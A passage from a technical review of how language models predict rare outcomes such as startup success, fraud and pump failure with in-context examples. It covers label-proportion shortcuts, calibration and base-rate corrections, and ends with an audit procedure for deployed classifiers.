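| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 20.9% | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% | 31% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 19.4% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
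| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 has the highest precision but barely beats the 11.0% that flagging every founder would score. Its precision is also uncertain. The results for the six parts of the dataset imply that it flagged only 42 of the 9,000 founders, 24 of them correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of roughly 42% to 71%.

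The models differ about a hundredfold in how often they predict success. Label proportions cannot have caused this, because the prompts had no examples, but the difference could mislead later tests of the shortcut. If Gemini-2.5-Flash were given a balanced set of examples and predicted success for half of the founders, it would seem to match the label proportion perfectly, but it predicts success for half of them without any examples. If DeepSeek-V3 predicted success for 10% after the same examples, it would seem unaffected by the label proportion, even though its rate would have risen about twentyfold.

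The scores also don't carry over directly to real investing. Chen and colleagues compare the models with Y Combinator, a startup accelerator whose picks succeed 3.2% of the time, and with leading venture capital firms, whose picks succeed 5.6% of the time. They scale these figures up to the benchmark's 9% success rate, but warn that precision doesn't scale linearly. If the success rate were 1.9% and the models' error rates stayed the same, GPT-4o's precision would be about 7.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's about 2.7%. GPT-4o's figure would still be higher than the leading firms' 5.6%, but those firms choose from a different pool of companies and can't invest in every one they like.

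The profiles do contain useful evidence, though it is far from decisive. In *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), a simple rule based on whether a founder had a previous exit (a sale or listing of an earlier company) had an F0.5 of 28.9% on VCBench validation data. A language model without examples scored 12.7%. A classifier with 28 career features reached 30.3%, with a precision of 33.3% and a recall of 22.2%. Since the base rate is 9%, being flagged by this classifier multiplies a founder's odds of success by about 5. A model that took its prior from a balanced prompt would give a flagged founder an 83% chance of success instead of 33%.

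### Fifty similar startups, half of them successful

In *Predicting Startup Success Using Large Language Models*, Maarouf, Bakiaj and Feuerriegel (2026) studied retrieving similar companies instead of similar founders. Their data come from Crunchbase, a database of startups, and cover 4,034 US companies founded between 2013 and 2015. They counted a company as successful if it was bought, went public or raised another round of funding between 2016 and 2020. This standard is much easier to meet than VCBench's, and 35% of the companies met it.

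The search represents each company by a list of numbers that combines structured data, such as its age, industry and number of founders, with an embedding of its description of itself. It uses cosine similarity to find the most similar successes and the most similar failures separately, and takes the same number of each, so a prompt with 50 examples always has 25 of each. Gemini 2.0 Flash answers with one word, "SUCCESS" or "FAILURE". The researchers replaced company names in the descriptions with "this company" to make it harder for the model to recognise a company.

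They balanced the examples because they worried that a prompt full of failures would lead the model to reflect the overall failure rate. This is close to the concern about label-proportion shortcuts, but they didn't test it by also prompting the model with the nearest 50 companies in their natural mix of labels.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which was 65.2% for Gemini without examples.

| Predictor | 10 examples | 20 | 30 | 50 |
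|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, similar companies | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemini, random companies | 67.3% | 69.3% | 68.6% | 70.2% |
| Logistic regression | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| Random forest | 61.6% | 61.7% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| XGBoost | 53.7% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 62.4% |

The three ordinary classifiers learned only from the retrieved companies that Gemini had in its prompt. Gemini beat them at every number of examples, but this is weak evidence of how it used the examples, because even with none it did about as well as the best classifier. Most of its advantage probably comes from what it learned in training about businesses and their descriptions.

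Retrieval added very little. Using fifty random companies as examples raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 5.0 points over no examples, and choosing similar companies added another 1.1. This last gain is smaller than the standard deviation across the five random splits of the data (1.3 points for random companies and 1.9 for similar ones). The paper's text gives a slightly larger gain because it lists the score for random companies as 69.6%, but in the results table that is the score for a different method, which takes half of the examples from the same industry.

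These results do rule out the simplest shortcut, because a model that followed only the label proportion would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The retrieved examples alternate between successes and failures, starting with the label of the most similar company, so a model could beat chance by copying the first label without reading about any company. Gemini's 70.2% with random companies is clearer evidence. Random examples give no information about a particular company, whatever their order, so Gemini must have been using the content of the query.

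Gemini may still have relied partly on the proportion of successes in its examples. Judging by its precision and recall, it predicted success for 36% of companies when given no examples and 40% when given 50 balanced ones, which could be a slight shift toward the examples' 50% success rate. But when the researchers repeated the 50-example setting in a robustness check, the implied share was 33%. The two 50-example runs differ by more than the increase from 36% to 40%, so the results don't show whether the balanced labels had any influence.

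### Where the evidence goes when the labels are balanced

Maarouf and colleagues didn't compare Gemini with a vote of the same neighbours, a comparison Wang and colleagues made for other tables. An unweighted vote would always tie, because the neighbours are 25 successes and 25 failures. A vote weighted by similarity would still work, and it would take almost no extra work to add because the search has already calculated the similarities.

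Such a vote can work because balancing moves the evidence out of the label counts and into the distances. The density formula for neighbours shows how. Let $V_+$ be the volume of the region around the query that the search must cover to find $K$ successes, and let $V_-$ be the volume it must cover to find $K$ failures. If there are $N_+$ successes and $N_-$ failures in the records, then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \frac{N_+}{N_-} \times \frac{K/(N_+V_+)}{K/(N_-V_-)} = \frac{V_-}{V_+}$$

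If the region containing the 25 nearest successes has twice the volume of the region containing the 25 nearest failures, the odds of success are 1 to 2. These odds already include the base rate. The volumes are very hard to estimate when each company is a long list of numbers, so the formula is more useful as an explanation than as a method. It shows that a model given balanced neighbours has to compare how closely the successes and the failures resemble the query, since the counts no longer contain that information.

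Balancing also brings in less relevant examples, a risk Mishra and colleagues note when examples are retrieved separately from each category. The risk is modest in the startup study. With 80% of the companies available to search, the 25 closest successes make up 2.2% of all successes, and the 25 closest failures make up 1.2% of all failures. In a VCBench pool of 3,000 founders, the 25 closest successes would make up 9% of all successes, and the 25 closest failures would make up 0.9% of all failures. Many of the successful founders retrieved as similar would therefore have little in common with the query.

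The study is also less relevant to investors with few records than it suggests. It proposes the method for firms that know the outcomes of only a few dozen companies, but its search chose from about 3,200 companies. A firm with 50 past deals would have to put all of them in the prompt, whatever their similarity or label mix.

### Three retrieved founders

A small 2026 preprint tested retrieval on VCBench itself by adding three retrieved founders to the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. On one part of the dataset, which had 81 successful founders, the model found one more of them with the examples than without them. The preprint's *NeurIPS Paper Checklist* describes the set-up and its limits.

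Correctly identifying one more successful founder raises recall by 1.2 percentage points. If the two versions disagreed about only one successful founder, retrieval would come out ahead half the time by chance alone. According to the preprint's checklist, the gain is small and a significance test would not be informative with so few successes.

Three examples are also too few to represent a 9% success rate, since the share of successes among them can only be zero or at least a third. If a model based its predictions on that share, they would move between extremes that have little to do with a founder's real chances.

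*Policy Induction* (2025) tested founders at almost the same base rate, with 100 successes and 1,000 failures. It avoids the problem differently, by giving the model a founder's profile and a written decision policy instead of a set of similar founders, so the model has no label proportion to follow when it makes a prediction.

### A base rate in one sentence

A prompt can also state the base rate. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) did this for 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. The task was to predict which companies would raise a Series A, usually their first large round of investment, within 18 months. Only 528 of the launches (0.78%) led to one.

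The prompts had no examples. They gave 11 facts about each launch, including its votes, comments, daily rank and number of makers, and stated that only 0.78% of launches succeed. Three Gemini models estimated the probability of success for 6,753 launches, 53 of which had led to a Series A.

| Predictor | Average probability | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.697 | 0.022 |
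| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | 0.713 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5% | 0.725 | 0.023 |
| Logistic regression | not reported | 0.825 | 0.044 |
| Same probability for every launch | 0.78% | 0.500 | 0.008 |

Average precision here is the area under the precision–recall curve. The Gemini models' averages amount to about 88 expected successes for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 for each of the other two, compared with the actual 53. These errors are sizeable, but small for an event this rare. A balanced set of examples would overstate the odds of success by a factor of 126.

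The models ranked the launches moderately well, though worse than a logistic regression trained on past launches, so they weren't just repeating the rate in the prompt. A model can take the general level of its predictions from a stated base rate and still use the features to distinguish cases.

It is less clear how much the sentence mattered, since Ihlamur and colleagues didn't run the prompts without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about half of the founders in VCBench, but here its average probability was 1.3%, and none of the three models gave any launch a probability above 50%. The tasks and answer formats also differ, so the stated rate may explain only part of this. Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that the newer models' low averages come from training that overcorrected for overconfidence, but they have no experiment to support that.

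A stated rate can also be wrong for a particular group. The share of launches that led to a Series A was 1.29% in 2020, during a funding boom, and 0.50% in 2022. The prompts gave the year of each launch, so a model with some knowledge of the market could have adjusted for this. Even without an adjustment, the stated rate would be off by less than a factor of 2 in every year from 2019 to 2024. Random examples are unlikely to give as good an estimate, because a sample needs 89 launches to have an even chance of including one success.

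### A test that would settle the question

The public half of VCBench has enough data for a direct test, with 4,500 founders, 405 of them successful. A researcher could divide the founders into three parts and use each part in turn for queries, drawing examples from the other two. All 405 successful founders and a random 1,215 of the failures would be enough queries, since AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. Each prompt would contain one query and ask for a probability.

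| Prompt | Examples and labels | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | None | The model's usual level and how well it ranks founders |
| Nearest founders | The 20 nearest, with true labels | Whether the model adds anything to a vote of the same founders |
| Changed share | The same 20, with 0, 2, 5, 10 or 15 marked as successes at random | How far the share alone moves the predictions, and whether it weakens the ranking |
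| Moved labels | The same 20, with five successes placed on the nearest or the farthest founders | Whether similarity matters when the share is fixed |
| Replaced founders | True successes and failures chosen to give the same shares | Whether the results depend on using false labels |

This comes to 14 prompts per founder, or about 23,000 for each model. The main result would be the AUROC at each share of successes. If a model's AUROC were clearly above 0.5 without examples but close to 0.5 on some of the prompts with changed shares, the label proportion would have displaced the information about founders that the model had from training. With this many queries, the margin of error near 0.5 would be about 0.03.

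AUROC can miss a partial shortcut, so the researcher should also change one feature at a time. For example, VCBench profiles mention any company the founder has previously sold, and this line is easy to add or remove. Suppose that, without examples, adding it raises the probability of success that a model predicts from 5% to 20%. A Bayesian who took 10 successes among 20 examples as a random sample would raise both figures, to about 35% and 72%, and the previous sale would still add the same amount to the log-odds. A model that gave 49% and 51% would be relying almost entirely on the proportion of successes in the examples.

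The search for the nearest founders with true labels should ignore previous exits, but the prompt should still include them. The neighbours' label proportion then can't contain all the evidence from exits, so a good model can use exits to improve on predictions from the proportion alone. Among queries with the same label proportion, the model should give higher probabilities to founders with previous exits.

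The votes need a cut-off well below 50%, chosen on a separate set of founders. At 50%, the votes would almost never predict a success, and nearly any model would look better by comparison.

The profiles should also stay anonymised. When Chen and colleagues hid only the founders' names, o3's recall rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, and they suspect that it identified many of the founders. A model that has memorised how a founder's company turned out would make the same prediction whatever the label proportion, which could easily be mistaken for careful comparison of features.

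## Countermeasures and what they cost

The right remedy depends on what the label proportion does to a model's predictions. A model may rank cases well but make all its probabilities too high or too low, and arithmetic can fix that. If its answers barely depend on the query, adjusting them can't help, because they contain almost no information about the query. Most published remedies address the first problem, and researchers have tested them mainly for accuracy or F1.

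### Choosing different examples

The simplest remedy is to give every class the same number of examples. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, under the name Class-few-shot. One of their four datasets consists of tweets labelled with four emotions, of which the rarest, optimism, makes up 8.7% of the test tweets. Compared with the same number of randomly drawn examples, balanced examples in random order raised F1 for optimism from 0.568 to 0.618 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.439 to 0.497 for Mixtral-8x7B, but only from 0.619 to 0.628 for Llama-3.3-70B. Grouping the examples by class, with the rarest class last, added about another 0.01, probably because of recency bias.

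Much of the gain may come from including the rare class at all. If 8.7% of tweets are optimistic, eight random examples will include none almost half the time. A prompt with one guaranteed optimistic example might do as well as a balanced one and would distort the label proportions less. F1 doesn't show how many false alarms came with the extra correct predictions. Those false alarms would matter more for an event much rarer than 8.7%.

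Szczęsny and colleagues drew their examples at random. Balancing retrieved neighbours has the further drawback of replacing close neighbours with distant ones, which may partly explain why it lowered accuracy on all 19 tables that Wang and colleagues tested.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, reweight the search instead of fixing the counts. Their starting point is the ratio between how common a case is among the queries ($P_t$) and among the stored examples ($P_c$), which they split into two parts:

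$$\frac{P_t(x,y)}{P_c(x,y)} = w + \beta, \qquad w = \frac{P_t(y)}{P_c(y)}, \qquad \beta = w\left(\frac{P_t(x\mid y)}{P_c(x\mid y)} - 1\right)$$

The first part, $w$, corrects for how common each class is. The second, $\beta$, corrects for differences within a class, such as stored frauds that are older than the current ones and follow different patterns. The researchers calculate a substitute for $w$ from the number of stored examples in each class, then search for the $\beta$ that gives the fewest errors on a balanced validation set. They multiply each example's similarity score by $w + \beta$ and pick the examples with the highest results.

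Reweighting was tested on four text-classification tasks, with stored examples in which the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. It raised accuracy from 37.83% to 43.29%, averaged over six ways of choosing eight examples. With plain nearest-neighbour search, the imbalance had lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 39.6%, and reweighting raised it to 44.4%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Duplicating rare examples, discarding common ones and using class weights alone had limited effects. Retrieving equal numbers from each class failed mainly because it weakened the similarity search.

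These gains may not carry over to fraud, because the test sets were balanced. Gao and colleagues assume that real queries are usually balanced too. If the proportion of failures in a factory's records matches the proportion among its pumps, $w$ is 1 for both classes, and favouring failures in the search would only distort the neighbours' label proportion. If the records hold 20 failures and 20 sound pumps but only 10% of pumps fail, $w$ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for failures and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for sound pumps, so the correct weights favour the common class. The validation set is another drawback, because it uses up labelled cases from the rarest class.

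Neither study tested for the shortcut, which would have required checking whether predictions still depended on the query at each label proportion.

### Correcting the model's probabilities

Calibration methods keep the examples as they are. They estimate how strongly the prompt favours each label regardless of the query, and divide that preference out:

$$\tilde q(y\mid x) \propto \frac{p(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y)}$$

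Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for label $y$, and $\hat p(y)$ is the estimated preference. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. With two labels, this is the same as subtracting the preference's log-odds from the model's log-odds.

Contextual calibration (Zhao et al., 2021) estimates a model's preference for each label by replacing the query with "N/A" in an otherwise unchanged prompt. Suppose a model gives "failed" a probability of 80% for "N/A" and 70% for a real pump. The odds are 4 and 7/3. Dividing the second by the first gives calibrated odds of 7/12, a probability of about 37%, so the prediction changes from "failed" to "survived".

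The later methods differ mainly in how they estimate the preference.

| Method | How it estimates the preference | Extra inputs to score per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration (2021) | Label probabilities for "N/A" | 1 |
| Domain-context calibration (2023) | Average over strings of random words from the task's own texts | 20 |
| Generative calibration (2023) | Average over new inputs that the model writes itself | 100, which the model must also write |
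| Batch calibration | Average over a batch of real, unlabelled queries | 0 |

Fei and colleagues proposed the second method because "N/A" is not neutral. On sentiment tasks, correcting GPT-J's probabilities with "N/A" biased it toward "positive". Their method instead uses strings of random words from the subject's vocabulary, as long as an average input but with no coherent meaning. On three sets of tweets about hate speech, irony and offensive language, GPT-J's average macro-F1 with eight examples was 50.8 without calibration, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with their method. The closest equivalent for a table might be rows with each value drawn at random from its column, but Fei and colleagues tested only text.

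Generative calibration has the clearest justification. Given the examples, a model can continue the prompt with new film reviews. Its average label probabilities for those reviews estimate the prior it has taken from the prompt. In tests on 12 tasks, using models from 2023 or earlier with up to 33 billion parameters, *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports macro-F1 gains of up to 27 points over uncalibrated predictions and up to 9 points over earlier calibration methods.

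In a more recent test, Guo and Yuan used the 45 conditions described earlier, in which models gave nearly every query the same label. Contextual calibration repaired only 16 of these, while batch calibration repaired 36. The examples were balanced in every condition, so the test shows how well the methods correct preferences for label words. The results could differ for preferences caused by unbalanced prompts.

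*TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, uses contextual and batch calibration to check whether known label biases could explain very lopsided predictions. This use makes sense even where calibration would be a poor remedy.

For rare events, a correction must restore the base rate as well as divide out the model's label preference. Contextual calibration assumes that an input without content should get the same probability for every label, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. For fraud, such an input should get the base rate instead. The problem is worse with batch calibration. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, subtracting the batch's average log-odds from every payment may put roughly half of them above a 50% probability of fraud. Guo and Yuan present the method as a way to locate a bias, not as a fix for deployed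 systems.

Calibration can also remove good evidence when the examples are retrieved neighbours. Suppose seven of a pump's eight nearest neighbours failed, and a model gives a failure probability of 87.5% both for this pump and for the input "N/A". Contextual calibration changes the pump's prediction to 50%, which is less accurate if 7/8 was a sound estimate for pumps like this one.

Retrieval also requires more computation. A fixed prompt needs only one estimate for all queries, but retrieved examples change with each query, so each query needs its own estimate. For 10,000 payments, contextual calibration would need 10,000 extra runs, domain-context calibration 200,000, and generative calibration a million, plus the computation for writing the inputs. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* describes the computation needed for separate estimates as potentially prohibitive.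 Contextual calibration needs more runs if the order of the label list also varies, since *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses one "N/A" run for each order.

All four methods need the model's probability for each label, but some commercial interfaces return only text. Running the same prompt 100 times and counting the answers gives a crude estimate. If "fraud" never appears in 100 runs, its probability could still be 0.1% or nearly 3%, and that difference matters a great deal when the base rate is 1%. Asking the model to state a probability is cheaper, but that number may not match how often the model is right.

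### Putting the base rate back

If the researcher knows the base rate, one multiplication corrects the prior:

$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{\text{true prior odds}}{\text{prompt's prior odds}}$$

Suppose a model gives a payment a 90% chance of fraud after a balanced prompt, and 1% of payments are fraudulent. The model's odds are 9, the prompt's prior odds are 1 and the true prior odds are 1/99. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, a probability of about 8.3%.

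*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* uses the same correction but follows earlier work in treating all labels as equally common. It also reports an attempt to estimate the true label frequencies from the model's outputs, but the estimates were so unstable that performance fell well below that of uncalibrated predictions. For a rare event, the rate should come from records of all cases, including those that raised no alarm.

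Moving the cut-off instead of correcting the probabilities gives the same decisions. If the prompt is balanced but the base rate is 1%, a corrected probability of 50% corresponds to a model probability of 99%. The best cut-off may be much lower. If checking a payment costs 2% of the loss from a typical fraud and prevents that loss 80% of the time, checking is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 2.5%, which corresponds to a model probability of about 72%.

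The prompt's prior odds in the formula should be the odds the model actually used, which can differ from those implied by the label proportion. With two positives among eight examples, the proportion implies odds of 1/3. If the model's log-odds move only half as far as the proportion implies, its effective prior odds are about 0.58, and dividing by 1/3 would make the corrected odds about 1.7 times too high. A balanced prompt avoids this problem, but a constant preference for one label can still distort the result.

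The correction doesn't help detect fraud if the model only follows the label proportion. After a balanced prompt, such a model gives every payment a 50% chance of fraud, and the formula corrects every answer to 1%. After a prompt with nine frauds among ten examples, it gives every payment a 90% chance. The prompt's prior odds are 9, so the corrected answer is again 1%. The average is right, but the model still can't distinguish suspicious payments from ordinary ones, so any cut-off flags either every payment or none.

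With retrieved neighbours, the correction should divide by the prior odds in the records searched, because the neighbours' label proportion also contains evidence about the query. The factory stores records of 20 failed and 20 sound pumps, although only 10% of its pumps fail. For a pump at 4.5 mm/s, nine in ten neighbours failed, which gives odds of 9. Multiplying by the true prior odds of 1/9 and dividing by the records' odds of 1 gives 1, the correct probability of 50%. Dividing by the prompt's own odds of 9 instead would give 10%, the factory's overall failure rate, and discard the evidence from the neighbours.

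### A second classifier that reverses wrong answers

Bulgakov and Turchin's method corrects predictions of rare events without estimating a prior. A small reasoning model with no examples in its prompt reads a case and writes out its reasoning and a conclusion. A classifier trained on past cases then reads the case and the reasoning and predicts whether the conclusion is right. If it predicts an error with enough confidence, the system reverses the conclusion.

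"Balanced outcome correction" gets its name from the expectation that right and wrong conclusions will be about equally common, which would make the second task easier to learn than the original one. In tests, the first model was right 68% to 74% of the time, so the second task was less lopsided than predicting cardiac arrest but still not really balanced.

| Task (share of positives) | Precision before → after | Recall before → after |
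|---|---|---|
| Complaints that end in a payment (21.5%) | 0.311 → 0.311 | 0.391 → 0.391 |
| Hospital readmission within 30 days (22.2%) | 0.316 → 0.356 | 0.160 → 0.453 |
| Cardiac arrest in hospital (2.3%) | 0.037 → 0.044 | 0.425 → 0.425 |

The method helped most with readmission, which isn't very rare. For cardiac arrest, judging by the figures, it removed about 70 of roughly 440 false alarms and found no additional cases. These results may slightly overstate the benefit, since the table uses the confidence thresholds that gave the best cost reduction on the test set.

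The method is also hard to use for someone with few records. The second classifier trained on 80% of the data, which was more than 7,000 hospital stays in the cardiac-arrest experiment. With that many labelled cases, an organisation could train an ordinary classifier to predict the event directly, but Bulgakov and Turchin compare their method only with the first model's uncorrected answers. Since the first model was given no examples, the experiment can't show whether the method would help against a label-proportion shortcut.

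### Giving the proportion a separate place in the system

A system can calculate the neighbour vote directly instead of leaving the language model to count labels. This takes almost no extra computation when the search has already found the neighbours. A small logistic regression, fitted on past cases with known outcomes, can then combine the vote's log-odds with the language model's. If the weight on the language model's answer is close to zero, the language model adds little to the vote, and the operator can stop paying for it.

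The regression needs enough positive cases to estimate those weights, and it must be refitted whenever the model or the search changes. It also can't recover evidence that the labels in the prompt have already displaced. One way to avoid this is to show the language model the query without the neighbours' labels, so that its answer depends on the features and the vote supplies the label evidence. The model then can't learn from comparing labelled cases. Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of votes and models, but they did not test whether a combined system like this avoids the shortcut.

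Another option is to run each query after several prompts with different label proportions and average the log-odds. Suppose the evidence about a pump has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of failure. After prompts with two and six failures among eight examples, a Bayesian who uses those proportions as priors gives odds of failure of 4/3 and 12. Averaging the log-odds gives odds of 4, the same as after a balanced prompt. The base-rate correction can then be applied. A model that only follows the label proportion gives odds of 1/3 and 3, so averaging its log-odds gives odds of 1 for every pump.

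Averaging makes predictions less dependent on one arbitrary prompt, but it can't restore missing evidence. Five prompts also take five times as much compute as one. The arithmetic holds only if moving from two failures to six shifts the model's prediction by the same amount for every query, which may not be true when the model is near its limits. There seems to be no published test of this method against the shortcut.

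An ordinary classifier avoids the problem altogether, since it has no prompt. It needs more labelled cases than a prompt does, and someone has to maintain it, but each prediction takes very little compute. On the four fraud datasets that Tan and colleagues used, the neural network TabM had a higher F1 than every language model. A language model is easier to justify when there are few records or the evidence is in free text, as with Maarouf and colleagues' company descriptions. Even then, an ordinary classifier is a useful baseline, because a language model that can't beat it is hard to justify.

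### An audit for a deployed classifier

An operator can check for the shortcut with a few hundred past cases. The following version assumes eight retrieved examples per prompt and a model that returns probabilities.

1. **Collect the cases.** Take 100 positives and 300 negatives with known outcomes, all more recent than the stored examples. Include cases that the classifier didn't flag, since a sample of past alarms would hide the events it missed.
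2. **Record the starting point.** For each case, save the model's probability, the neighbours' labels and distances, and the prediction of a weighted vote. Run the model once more without examples.
3. **Change only the labels.** Keep each query and its eight neighbours, but mark zero, two and then six of them as positive, choosing which ones at random. At each proportion, check whether the model still ranks the true positives above the negatives.
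4. **Change only the query.** Alter one feature that experts agree is important, such as a pump's vibration, and leave the examples alone. Compare the change in log-odds with the change when the prompt has no examples.
5. **Look at the split neighbourhoods.** Among cases with the same number of positive neighbours, check whether the model ranks the true positives higher than the vote does.
6. **Set the level last.** Correct the prior, choose a cut-off from the cost of a check and the cost of a missed event, and calculate precision and recall at the real base rate on cases that did not help to set the cut-off.

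Steps 2 to 4 take about 2,800 model runs if step 4 tests each altered query both with and without examples. With 100 positives and 300 negatives, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a complete loss of ranking but not a slight one. Steps 3 and 4 involve false labels and invented features, so their results are more trustworthy if step 5, which uses only real data, agrees with them.

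If changing the labels shifts the level of the model's predictions but never the ranking of cases, correcting the prior is probably enough. If the model ranks cases well without examples but poorly with relabelled ones, the labels are overriding what it learned in training, and the operator should try giving it only the query and adding the vote separately. If the model ranks no better than the vote in step 5, the vote is the cheaper choice. If it ranks poorly in every test, the operator should replace it with an ordinary classifier or a better model.

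Accuracy on a balanced test set can't replace these checks. Guo and Yuan point out that a model giving every query the same label still scores 50%, which looks like ordinary poor performance. They suggest examining the log-odds directly. In their experiments, a value more than 3 away from zero identified nearly constant answers with 92.5% precision. That threshold won't work for rare events, because at a 1% base rate a sound classifier's log-odds for an uninformative case are about −4.6. The operator should instead look at how much the log-odds differ between queries, and repeat the audit whenever the model, the search or the stored cases change.
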